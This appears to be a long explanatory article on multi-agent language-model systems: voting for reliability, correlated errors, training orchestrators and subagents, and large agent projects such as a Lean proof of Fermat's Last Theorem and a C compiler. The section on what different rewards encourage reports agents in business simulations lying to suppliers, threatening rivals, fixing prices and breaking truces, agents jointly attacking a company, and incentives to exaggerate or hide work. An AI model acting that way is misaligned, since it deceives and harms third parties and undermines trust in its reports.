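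Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it must contain w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins this mirrored sequence, which has the probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. Dividing one by the other gives (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the overall odds are pᵏ to (1 − p)ᵏ, and

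P(right) = pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.9, the odds that one vote is right are 9 to 1. A lead of three votes raises them to 729 to 1, which makes the answer right 99.86% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy if p is below one half. With p = 0.4, a lead of three reduces the probability of a right answer from 40% to 23%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had failed with far fewer disks, because one wrong move ruins the solution.

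The researchers gave every move to a new agent that saw only the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. It answered with the next move and the resulting position. They sampled several answers for each move until one led by three votes, then passed the new position on to the next agent. If every move has the same p, the probability of solving the whole puzzle is P(right) multiplied by itself 1,048,575 times:

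| Lead required | Puzzle solved if p = 0.99 | Puzzle solved if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | Practically never | Practically never |
| 2 votes | Practically never | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, completed the puzzle without error. It got about one in a thousand answers of normal length wrong, so three votes were enough.

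The method also scales well, because the required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With p = 0.999 and a target of 95% success, a million steps need a lead of three and a trillion steps need a lead of five. Each move needs about k ÷ (2p − 1) votes on average, or roughly three million votes for the whole puzzle. Voting only at the end would not work, because two long solutions with different mistakes would almost never match.

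Meyerson and colleagues call this a multi-agent advantage, but each "agent" made one move and stopped, and an ordinary program controlled the order, so the system was closer to a workflow with voting. The researchers knew that a short computer program can solve the puzzle perfectly, and chose it to test whether models could carry out a plan for a very long time. They supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves, whereas deciding on the steps would be much of the work in moving an online shop to a new payment company.

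### When agents make the same mistakes

The voting formula also assumes that each vote is an independent chance to be right. A model that is right 99.9% of the time might make random errors, and voting would remove nearly all of them. But it might instead get the same 0.1% of moves wrong every time. Voting would not remove those errors, and in the million-move puzzle the agents would agree on the wrong answer for about a thousand moves.

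GPT-4.1 mini's errors on the puzzle were mostly random slips. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. One move in the full run still took 18 rounds to settle. The researchers also threw out any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. This left fewer moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

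A formula from statistics gives the size of the problem. If n agents make errors with the same variance v and a correlation of r between each pair, the variance of their average error is

(v ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For m independent agents it would be v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten agents count as ten when r is 0 and as one when r is 1. For values in between, the effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ r, however many agents join. The formula is exact for averages, such as the mean of several price estimates, but only approximate for votes.

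Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges, and a thousand similar models would be equivalent to less than 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such question. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy barely helped.

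Some of those shared errors may not be errors, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. But models also share mistakes on questions with definite answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Using more accurate models may therefore make a panel less diverse.

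Correlations between pairs of models may not show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter. Each pair looks independent, but all three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measured β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A vote, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions.

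Among 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, β was 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems, more than twice what the pairwise correlations predicted, though this figure rests on only 17 problems that every model missed. On a mix of easier tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7% of the questions. Choosing the right model for each question could therefore add up to 4.4 points, but doing so in advance was very hard. When Chen had a language model choose which of the 15 should answer each question, it picked the same one every time and gained nothing.

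The limit of 1 − β doesn't apply to a team that combines its members' findings into a new answer, as an orchestrator could do with the bus budget and the maintenance contract. For a proof, a reliable checker can also find the one correct attempt among many, without needing a majority to agree on it.

When a team relies on voting, adding different agents helps more than adding copies of the same one. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two diverse agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones in tests with small models. Varying only the agents' instructions helped somewhat. When eight agents voted on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 93.7% with different personas and 90.5% with the same one.

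However, diversity doesn't always make up for a weak member. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in orchestrated teams, those teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. But debating teams gained about 2 points from mixing.

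## How models learn to work in teams

The models in most of these experiments had learned to work alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own answer, so the model never has to explain a task to an agent that can't see its context window, or rely on a report without seeing the evidence behind it. Anthropic's first lead agent showed this weakness in its one-line assignments about the semiconductor shortage.

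Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, tested models with and without subagents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Ling-3-Flash, a mid-sized model, answered 59.0% of the questions alone and 58.0% when it could create subagents. Larger models benefited from subagents. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, improved from 67.4% to 75.3%. After the researchers trained Ling-3-Flash to delegate, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with subagents, so it had become better at research as well as at teamwork.

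### One reward for three agents

Suppose an orchestrator and two subagents investigate whether a city saved money by buying electric buses, and the right answer is no. In the first attempt, one subagent correctly reports that the fuel bill fell by half, but the other wrongly reports that the batteries never needed replacing. The orchestrator opens the maintenance contract itself, notices the mistake and answers "no". In the second attempt, both reports are right, but the orchestrator overlooks the battery replacements and answers "yes".

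A program that checks only the final answer gives the first attempt a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. If all three agents share each attempt's reward, training strengthens the false report about the batteries and weakens two good reports. A single reward for the group's result doesn't show which agent earned it. This is called the credit-assignment problem.

The usual training method runs several attempts at the same task and compares them. Each attempt j gets an "advantage",

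Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − average reward) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two of four attempts succeed, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful attempts get +1 and the failed ones −1. Training then makes the text in successful attempts more likely and the text in failed ones less likely. The false report about the batteries gets +1 along with everything else in its attempt.

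### Kimi's agent swarm

The Chinese company Moonshot AI avoided part of the problem by training only the orchestrator. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a model that can create its own subagents, without roles or a workflow fixed in advance. Training goes roughly like this:

1. The orchestrator gets a task that would take one agent too many steps, such as a search with many independent parts. The prompt doesn't tell it to use subagents.
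2. At each stage it either calls a tool itself or creates a group of subagents and gives each an assignment.
3. The subagents work in parallel and send back their results. They run on an earlier version of the model, which stays frozen, meaning that this training never changes it.
4. The orchestrator uses the results to choose its next action, and eventually gives a final answer.
5. The training program scores the attempt, compares it with other attempts at the same task, and adjusts only the orchestrator.

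The orchestrator treats a subagent's report as an observation that may contain mistakes, like a web page. The orchestrator can learn to write clearer assignments or check suspicious reports, but the subagents can't learn to write better reports. Moonshot saved computation by starting with small subagents and moving to larger ones later.

Rewarding only correct answers did not reliably produce parallel work. The orchestrator tended to do everything itself, a failure the report calls serial collapse. Moonshot therefore used a reward with three parts:

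r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance).

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. On its own, this would encourage it to create dozens with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards it for assignments that subagents complete. Subagents can also complete pointless assignments, but the weights on both parts, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so that the reward eventually depends only on the quality of the final result.

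Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps", which include only the slowest subagent's steps from each parallel group. If the orchestrator uses one step to create three subagents, and they take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. Dividing the same work into 17, 17 and 18 steps would reduce the total to 19. Adding a fourth subagent would reduce it only if that shortened the longest run.

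The trained model did better with subagents than alone on all three tests that Moonshot reported. Its score rose from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, and from 41.6% to 58.3% on an internal test designed for parallel work. On WideSearch, the model also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast with subagents as it did alone, and this advantage grew with the target score. When Moonshot raised the target from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time roughly quadrupled, while the model with subagents remained fast. Kimi's announcement of the model also mentions an 80% reduction in runtime in internal tests.

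The speed gains are convincing, but the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp is partly due to a weak comparison. The single agent that scored 60.6% couldn't clear its context window. When it could discard old material, it scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. The swarm could also use much more total computation, because critical steps exclude the work of every subagent but the slowest. Since Moonshot compared the trained model with and without subagents, these figures don't show how much the training contributed.

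Moonshot has kept the method but enlarged the swarm. The original could use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, while the K3 version described in Kimi's *Agent Swarm* can use 300 subagents and 4,000 steps.

### Training the subagents as well

Developers can also freeze the main agent and train its subagents, which is useful if the main agent is a commercial model that they can't modify. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes search subagents that earn a reward when a frozen model answers correctly using the documents they found.

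Training both at once brings back the credit-assignment problem. Wu and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company Ant Group, dealt with it in a method called LEAD-RL, which uses another model to judge each subagent's report. The judge receives the question, the right answer, the assignment, the report and what the subagent's tools returned, but not the team's final answer. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report's advantage can't be negative, a harmful report's can't be positive, and a neutral report keeps the team's advantage. In the bus example, the false report about the batteries would get 0 instead of +1, and the two good reports in the failed attempt would get 0 instead of −1.

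The researchers compared this with simpler methods on BrowseComp, starting each time from a version of Ling-3-Flash that had already learned from example runs:

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Then reinforcement learning for the orchestrator only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
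| Then for all agents, with a shared reward | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Then for all agents, with judged reports (LEAD-RL) | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Both simpler kinds of reinforcement learning made the model slightly less accurate. LEAD-RL improved accuracy by only one point, which could be chance, but it cut the number of critical steps by 40%. Most of the improvement in accuracy came before reinforcement learning, when the examples added 14.5 points to the original model's score of 58.0% with subagents.

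The second row is not a fair test of Moonshot's method, because Kimi K2.5 is a far larger model and Moonshot also rewarded parallel work. LEAD-RL may be harder to apply to the strongest models, because its judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scores higher on BrowseComp than the model it helped to train.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, had more success with a shared reward. Their teams have no orchestrator and no roles. Every agent is a copy of the same model and decides for itself when to work alone, send a message or read one. The team succeeds if at least one agent gives the right answer, and a successful team earns

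R = 1 − 0.25 × (share of its token allowance used).

A failed team gets a reward of 0. For each problem, the researchers compare eight separate teams and give everything a team wrote the same advantage, without trying to identify which agent deserves the credit. If false reports are more common in failed teams than in successful ones, training will gradually discourage them, even though some get rewarded by accident.

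In one task, each agent received a private number and the team had to return all the numbers in order. This gets harder as the team grows. If each number reaches a given agent 90% of the time, that agent collects the full set 73% of the time in a team of four, but only 21% in a team of sixteen. Jha and colleagues trained teams of four and then tested larger teams. Teams of eight solved more than 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative with the same budget, so the alternative solved fewer than 4% of them.

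In the other task, agents searched a maze for the exit, which any of them could have found alone. Communication nearly halved repeated searching, and teams beat the same number of independent agents by up to 9.4 points with equal compute. However, the models were very small (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) and the tasks were artificial. A shared reward may work less well for research on the open web, where a run has hundreds of steps and many more ways to succeed or fail by luck.

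Other laboratories have trained orchestrators with different rewards. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) adds rewards for correctly formatted tool calls, making several calls at once and efficiency. Zhang (2026) surveyed the field up to May 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and called Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic had described how their coding products use subagents, but not whether they trained models to coordinate. Zhang also found no method that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop. The token penalty in *s³* is a step toward such training, since a successful team gets a higher reward if it finishes early.

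### Learning to organise without retraining

A team can also learn better ways of working while its models stay the same. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues tested this in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) with two teams of three models. One team learned from 15 mathematics problems and the other from 25 science questions.

The mathematics team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. It began with an ordinary debate and a vote. After each attempt, o3-mini read the transcript and proposed changes to the roles, the stages of the discussion or the models taking part in each stage. The team tried each new strategy on the same problem and, if it worked, on five others. The researchers kept ten strategies that complemented one another.

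One strategy reflected the members' habits. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes found cases the others missed but also made mistakes. It therefore presented its reasoning but took no part in the next stage, in which the other two members checked the disputed steps.

On a new problem, the team runs all ten strategies, each of which produces an answer with a short written argument. One member then reads the arguments and chooses an answer. The average results were:

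| Percentage correct | Five mathematics and physics tests | Three knowledge and logic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest member | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Three copies of one model, with the same strategies | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| One model playing every role, with about the same computation | 58.7 | 72.1 |
| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0 | 79.6 |
| The team | 66.7 | 72.8 |
| Perfect choice among the team's answers | 75.2 | 87.9 |

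The mathematics team beat its strongest member by 17.9 points, but a single model with the same computation achieved more than half of that gain. The remaining 8 points seem to depend on using different models, because three copies of o3-mini did slightly worse than one copy playing every role. The knowledge team beat a single model with the same computation by only 0.7 points.

Pappu and colleagues put more weight on the mathematics team's score, which was higher than always picking the best of its members' separate answers would have given. They conclude that discussion produced solutions no member had found alone. It certainly did on one competition problem, where all three first answers were wrong. There, o3-mini had the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude checked the result. But the comparison is too easy to serve as general evidence for discussion,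 because extra computation can also produce new answers. On three of the five tests, o3-mini playing every role also scored higher than always picking the best separate answer.

The gains were largest where a correct argument was easiest to recognise, a property that psychologists who study human groups call demonstrability. To measure it, the researchers showed ten outside models one correct and one incorrect argument from the team and recorded how often they chose the correct one. Across eight tests, the rank correlation between this score and the team's improvement over its strongest member was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

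This makes sense, because the other members must accept a valid correction during the discussion instead of talking its author out of it, and one member must then choose the right answer from the ten. Anyone can check a mathematical answer by recounting the cases, but a plausible false claim about chemistry is harder to expose. The knowledge team had a right answer among its candidates 87.9% of the time but chose one only 72.8% of the time.

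However, the correlation comes from only eight tests, and it doesn't show that making arguments easier to check would improve a team. The researchers also deliberately chose older models because stronger ones would have got nearly everything right on several of the tests.

### What different rewards encourage

Training agents to work in teams can also teach them unwanted habits. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson considers what agents might learn when they share a reward, when they get a larger reward for contributing more than their teammates, and when they compete.

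Agents that share a reward may become too willing to follow the group. A good subagent accepts assignments from another agent, but it might also accept one that conflicts with its user's instructions. OpenAI thinks training models as subagents contributed to a July 2026 incident in which its agents jointly attacked another company. A limit on tokens may also lead agents to write terse messages that people find hard to read.

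Anderson predicts that if each agent's reward depends on its contribution relative to the others, agents will have a reason to exaggerate their own work, rely on the others' efforts or hide useful findings so that no other agent can claim them. *s³* provides some evidence for a related problem. When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own success, cooperation broke down. Sending a message uses the sender's tokens but benefits its teammates.

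Some rivalry can still be useful. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), members of a team competed to lead it. In one team, a weak planner had been passing tasks to a strong web agent, which doubled the number of model calls. Competition put the web agent in charge, and the agent then did the work alone. But in another team, competition promoted a weak member, and the score fell to 15.1, compared with 21.5 for a team that improved itself without competition.

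Direct competition may encourage agents to deceive and exploit one another. The best evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest by the company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-agent test on which the Arena is based. In that test, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Each agent's score is the money it has at the end.

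Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices there. According to Anderson, Claude models also lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to the models' practice at business tasks and their training to resist manipulation by hostile agents. The resistance training was meant to protect Claude, but an agent that learns to expect hostility may also learn to be hostile first.

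Anthropic removed both parts from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no deception, but the model still joined price cartels, less often than earlier versions did. Anderson's claim that the behaviour disappeared is therefore slightly too strong. The model also earned less money. These results support Anthropic's explanation but don't show which part of the training was responsible, and other differences between the models may also have mattered.

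The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Claude Opus 5 also invented offers from competing suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, yet later proposed similar arrangements. It broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Kimi's. It still lost the July contest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished with about $7,400, compared with $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed.

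## What large teams of agents have produced

A question from a benchmark such as BrowseComp takes a team of agents minutes or hours. In 2026, AI companies also gave teams projects that would take people months or years. The companies rarely gave a single agent the same project and the same amount of computation, so the results are better evidence of what teams can produce than of how much working as a team helped.

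| Project | Agents | Time | Computation | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (Cursor, January) | Hundreds at once | Nearly a week | Trillions of tokens | The goal and the harness |
| C compiler (Anthropic, February) | 16 | Two weeks | 140 million output tokens, just under $20,000 | Tests and some design decisions |
| Search for software flaws (Anthropic, August) | 45 | Not given | 27 million tokens | A list of 15 projects |
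| Fantasy games (Anthropic, August) | 10 to 80 | 12 hours | Not given | A prompt |
| Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic, September) | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion output tokens | A special platform and occasional priorities |
| Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI, September) | About 10,000 at once | 88 hours, plus 17 for the formal proof | 130 billion output tokens, several million dollars | Changes of direction and an exchange of ideas between groups |
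| Fermat again (Anthropic, November) | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion output tokens | 60 statements to prove and 47 finished proofs |
| Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, one case (Google DeepMind, December) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Guidance from one mathematician |

### Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995. Mathematicians have since wanted to formalise the proof, which means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A proof in Lean can't skip steps, however obvious, and most of the earlier mathematics that Wiles relied on hadn't been written in Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to formalise the theorem in 2024, and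 people expected the work to take years.

In August 2026, dozens of agents finished a complete formal proof 11 days after they started. They ran an unreleased model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. It works like this:

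1. Each statement to prove has its own card in a shared graph, with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top.
2. Any agent can split a hard statement into smaller ones. A Lean proof links them, so that proving the smaller statements also proves the larger one.
3. An agent that needs work asks the graph which unproved statements are ready. It can also search the cards in ordinary English and reuse a result instead of proving it again.
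4. When Lean accepts a proof, the card changes to "proved", and every agent can see this.

The argument for Fermat's Last Theorem divides well. It first supposes that some numbers break the theorem. One can use these numbers to construct a curve with strange properties, called the Frey curve. Wiles's part of the argument shows that this curve must be modular, meaning it corresponds to a highly symmetrical kind of function. Ribet's theorem then leads to a function that can't exist, so the numbers can't exist either. Agents that use Wiles's result need to know exactly what it states but not how to prove it, so work on both parts can go on at once.

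Lean can check a proof, but it can't generally determine whether an unproved statement is false, so the agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this caught several false statements early. The agents also corrected one another's plans. On the fourth day, one noticed that a result another had estimated at a few days' work depended on a theorem that the project expected to take months. Their estimates were sometimes too pessimistic. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening.

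People wrote no mathematics during the run except the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally suggested priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." The agents still relied heavily on human work. They followed a 1995 account of Wiles's proof and adapted 106 files from two human projects, one of them Buzzard's.

Buzzard compiled the 13 million lines and confirmed that the proof is correct. He writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new about the theorem from it, because hardly anyone doubted Wiles's proof. He finds the work exciting because agents may soon be able to check new research as people write it. His own project received £1 million for five years, and he wonders whether Anthropic spent more.

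### The same theorem with a thousand agents

In November, 1,000 agents proved the theorem again, this time with an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the harness, which was made of general-purpose tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because one shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and sent their proofs to a code repository, where a grader checked them.

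One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The prompt told the lead to divide up the work and the helpers to wait for assignments and ask if anything was unclear. The harness reminded the lead 19 times how much time was left and encouraged it to keep going.

The team used a third as many output tokens as the one in September, and its proof was a seventh as long. But the model was newer and the agents had a head start, so these differences don't show that a bigger team is more efficient. The agents started with 47 smaller results from September and a list of 60 statements, made up of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a proof, so the list saved the lead some of its hardest work. Imperatrice (2026), in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, fairly describes the run as a show of strength and not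 a new proof.

DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia, considers a proof of this size too large and interconnected for any single agent. The failed attempts are weak evidence for that, since teams made some of them. The time required is a strong argument for a team, because one agent writing 100 tokens a second without stopping would need nearly two years to write the six billion tokens of the September run.

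A proof checker also spares agents from having to decide whether to trust each other's work, as they must in most teams. An orchestrator that receives half a page on bus maintenance has to make that decision, but an agent can build on a theorem in Lean without knowing who proved it or how. If nobody had checked the proofs in September, and each of the 29,511 theorems had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in a trillion. Because Lean rejects faulty proofs, a mistake wastes the tokens used on that proof but does no further damage.

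### Ten thousand agents and a new proof

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. The agents had to find a proof that nobody knew, whereas Wiles had already supplied the ideas for Fermat's Last Theorem.

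OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how researchers guided the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. A team of nearly 100 agents then solved a similar problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. The researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Later they used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the rest, including the group that found the proof. This resembles the phases that Lattimer and colleagues used to stop agents from all settling on one approach.

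The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, which is surprisingly few for a team of this size. If 10,000 agents each wrote to all the others once, they would send almost 100 million. Most agents must have heard from only a small part of the team, unless many messages went to a whole group at once.

The agents also started from a good human idea. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular flows from infinite sequences of smooth layers. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had solved closely related problems with the same strategy and help from several AI models, after most of a year's work. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours of their progress. So a small group of people with AI assistance could get close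 to this result, though far more slowly.

### The Cohen–Lenstra team

Google DeepMind's result from December 2026 concerns how numbers break down into primes. Every whole number greater than 1 does this in exactly one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If we include the square root of −5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). An object called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in each system.

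In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. For number systems that include the square root of a negative number, they predicted that class groups have, on average, exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity (the group's equivalent of the number 1). Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for third powers in 1971. For fifth powers, they couldn't even show that the average had an upper limit, as 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explains.

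Google DeepMind claims to have proved the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture in a 191-page paper. A multi-agent system called Cogentic, running an internal version of Gemini 4, produced both the original discovery and the later steps, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided Cogentic and also used another system, Aletheia 2. DeepMind says it has checked the main theorem in Lean and will publish the code soon. A second paper, of 70 pages, proves a related result about third powers.

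The Cogentic team may have been much smaller than OpenAI's. *Danus* (2026), a paper about another system for mathematical research, notes that "multi-agent" in this field usually means agents with different roles. The original Aletheia had only three parts, one to propose a proof, one to check it and one to revise it.

A week earlier, Google researchers had posted six papers that Cogentic produced from problem statements alone, without a mathematician's guidance, as 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*. One proves a better limit on how long it takes to factor large numbers, the first improvement to the comparable limit since 1992, but the method is too slow to use in practice. In August, Google (2026) also reported that teams of agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash for hours or days had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

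### A C compiler by sixteen agents

Software has no equivalent of Lean in everyday use, so teams of coding agents usually depend on tests. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, is a good project for them because many compiler tests already exist. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for C.

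The simple harness ran each agent in a loop that started a fresh session whenever the last one ended. To claim a task, an agent put a text file with the task's name in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. The agents had no orchestrator and did not message each other. Some had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or keeping the documentation up to date.

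Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. This stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which amounts to one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. In a new test, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel didn't work, the fault had to involve the files compiled by the agents' compiler. Different agents could then look for different bugs at the same time.

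The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code. It can build a working Linux for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026).

Some parts of the compiler never worked properly. The agents couldn't write a compact enough version of the code that starts Linux on one of the processor families. Their version took up more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that step. The agents' assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of compiling, were still buggy. The programs the compiler produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. By the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked before,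 and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining problems but didn't fully succeed.

He didn't report a run with one agent and the same budget, but he had used the project to test earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler could pass large test suites, though that compiler couldn't compile any large real project. Some of the progress therefore came from a better model, and not only from the team.

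### Cursor's browser

A few weeks earlier, the coding company Cursor had used a much bigger team of agents to write a web browser from scratch. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that a single agent had failed because the task overwhelmed it. Cursor then tried agents of equal rank that used locks to claim work, much as Carlini's did. ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026) reports that the locks became a bottleneck and the agents avoided risky work.

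Cursor's next design gave the agents different jobs. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Hundreds of workers could add code to the same branch of the repository with few conflicts. According to Cursor, they wrote more than a million lines in close to a week.

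The number of lines is a poor measure of the browser's quality. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Fortune (2026) that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today", though he thought it was better than anything earlier models could have made. The agents used trillions of tokens. If they all went into the browser, each line took more than a million tokens. Carlini's compiler took about 21,000 tokens per line, counting everything his agents read and wrote.

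In another Cursor project, agents replaced the framework behind the interface of Cursor's own product, adding 266,000 lines of code and removing 193,000 over more than three weeks. The result passed the automatic tests, but Cursor said it still needed careful review. Hard engineering doesn't always need a team. In a smaller project, one long-running agent made a product's video rendering 25 times as fast.

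### Finding flaws and making games

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, come closer to a fair comparison. In them, 45 agents with identical instructions looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They coordinated through a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched a part of the code that the researchers had chosen.

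With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three. But roughly half of the team's flaws were outside the core code where the independent agents had to look. Within the core code, both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

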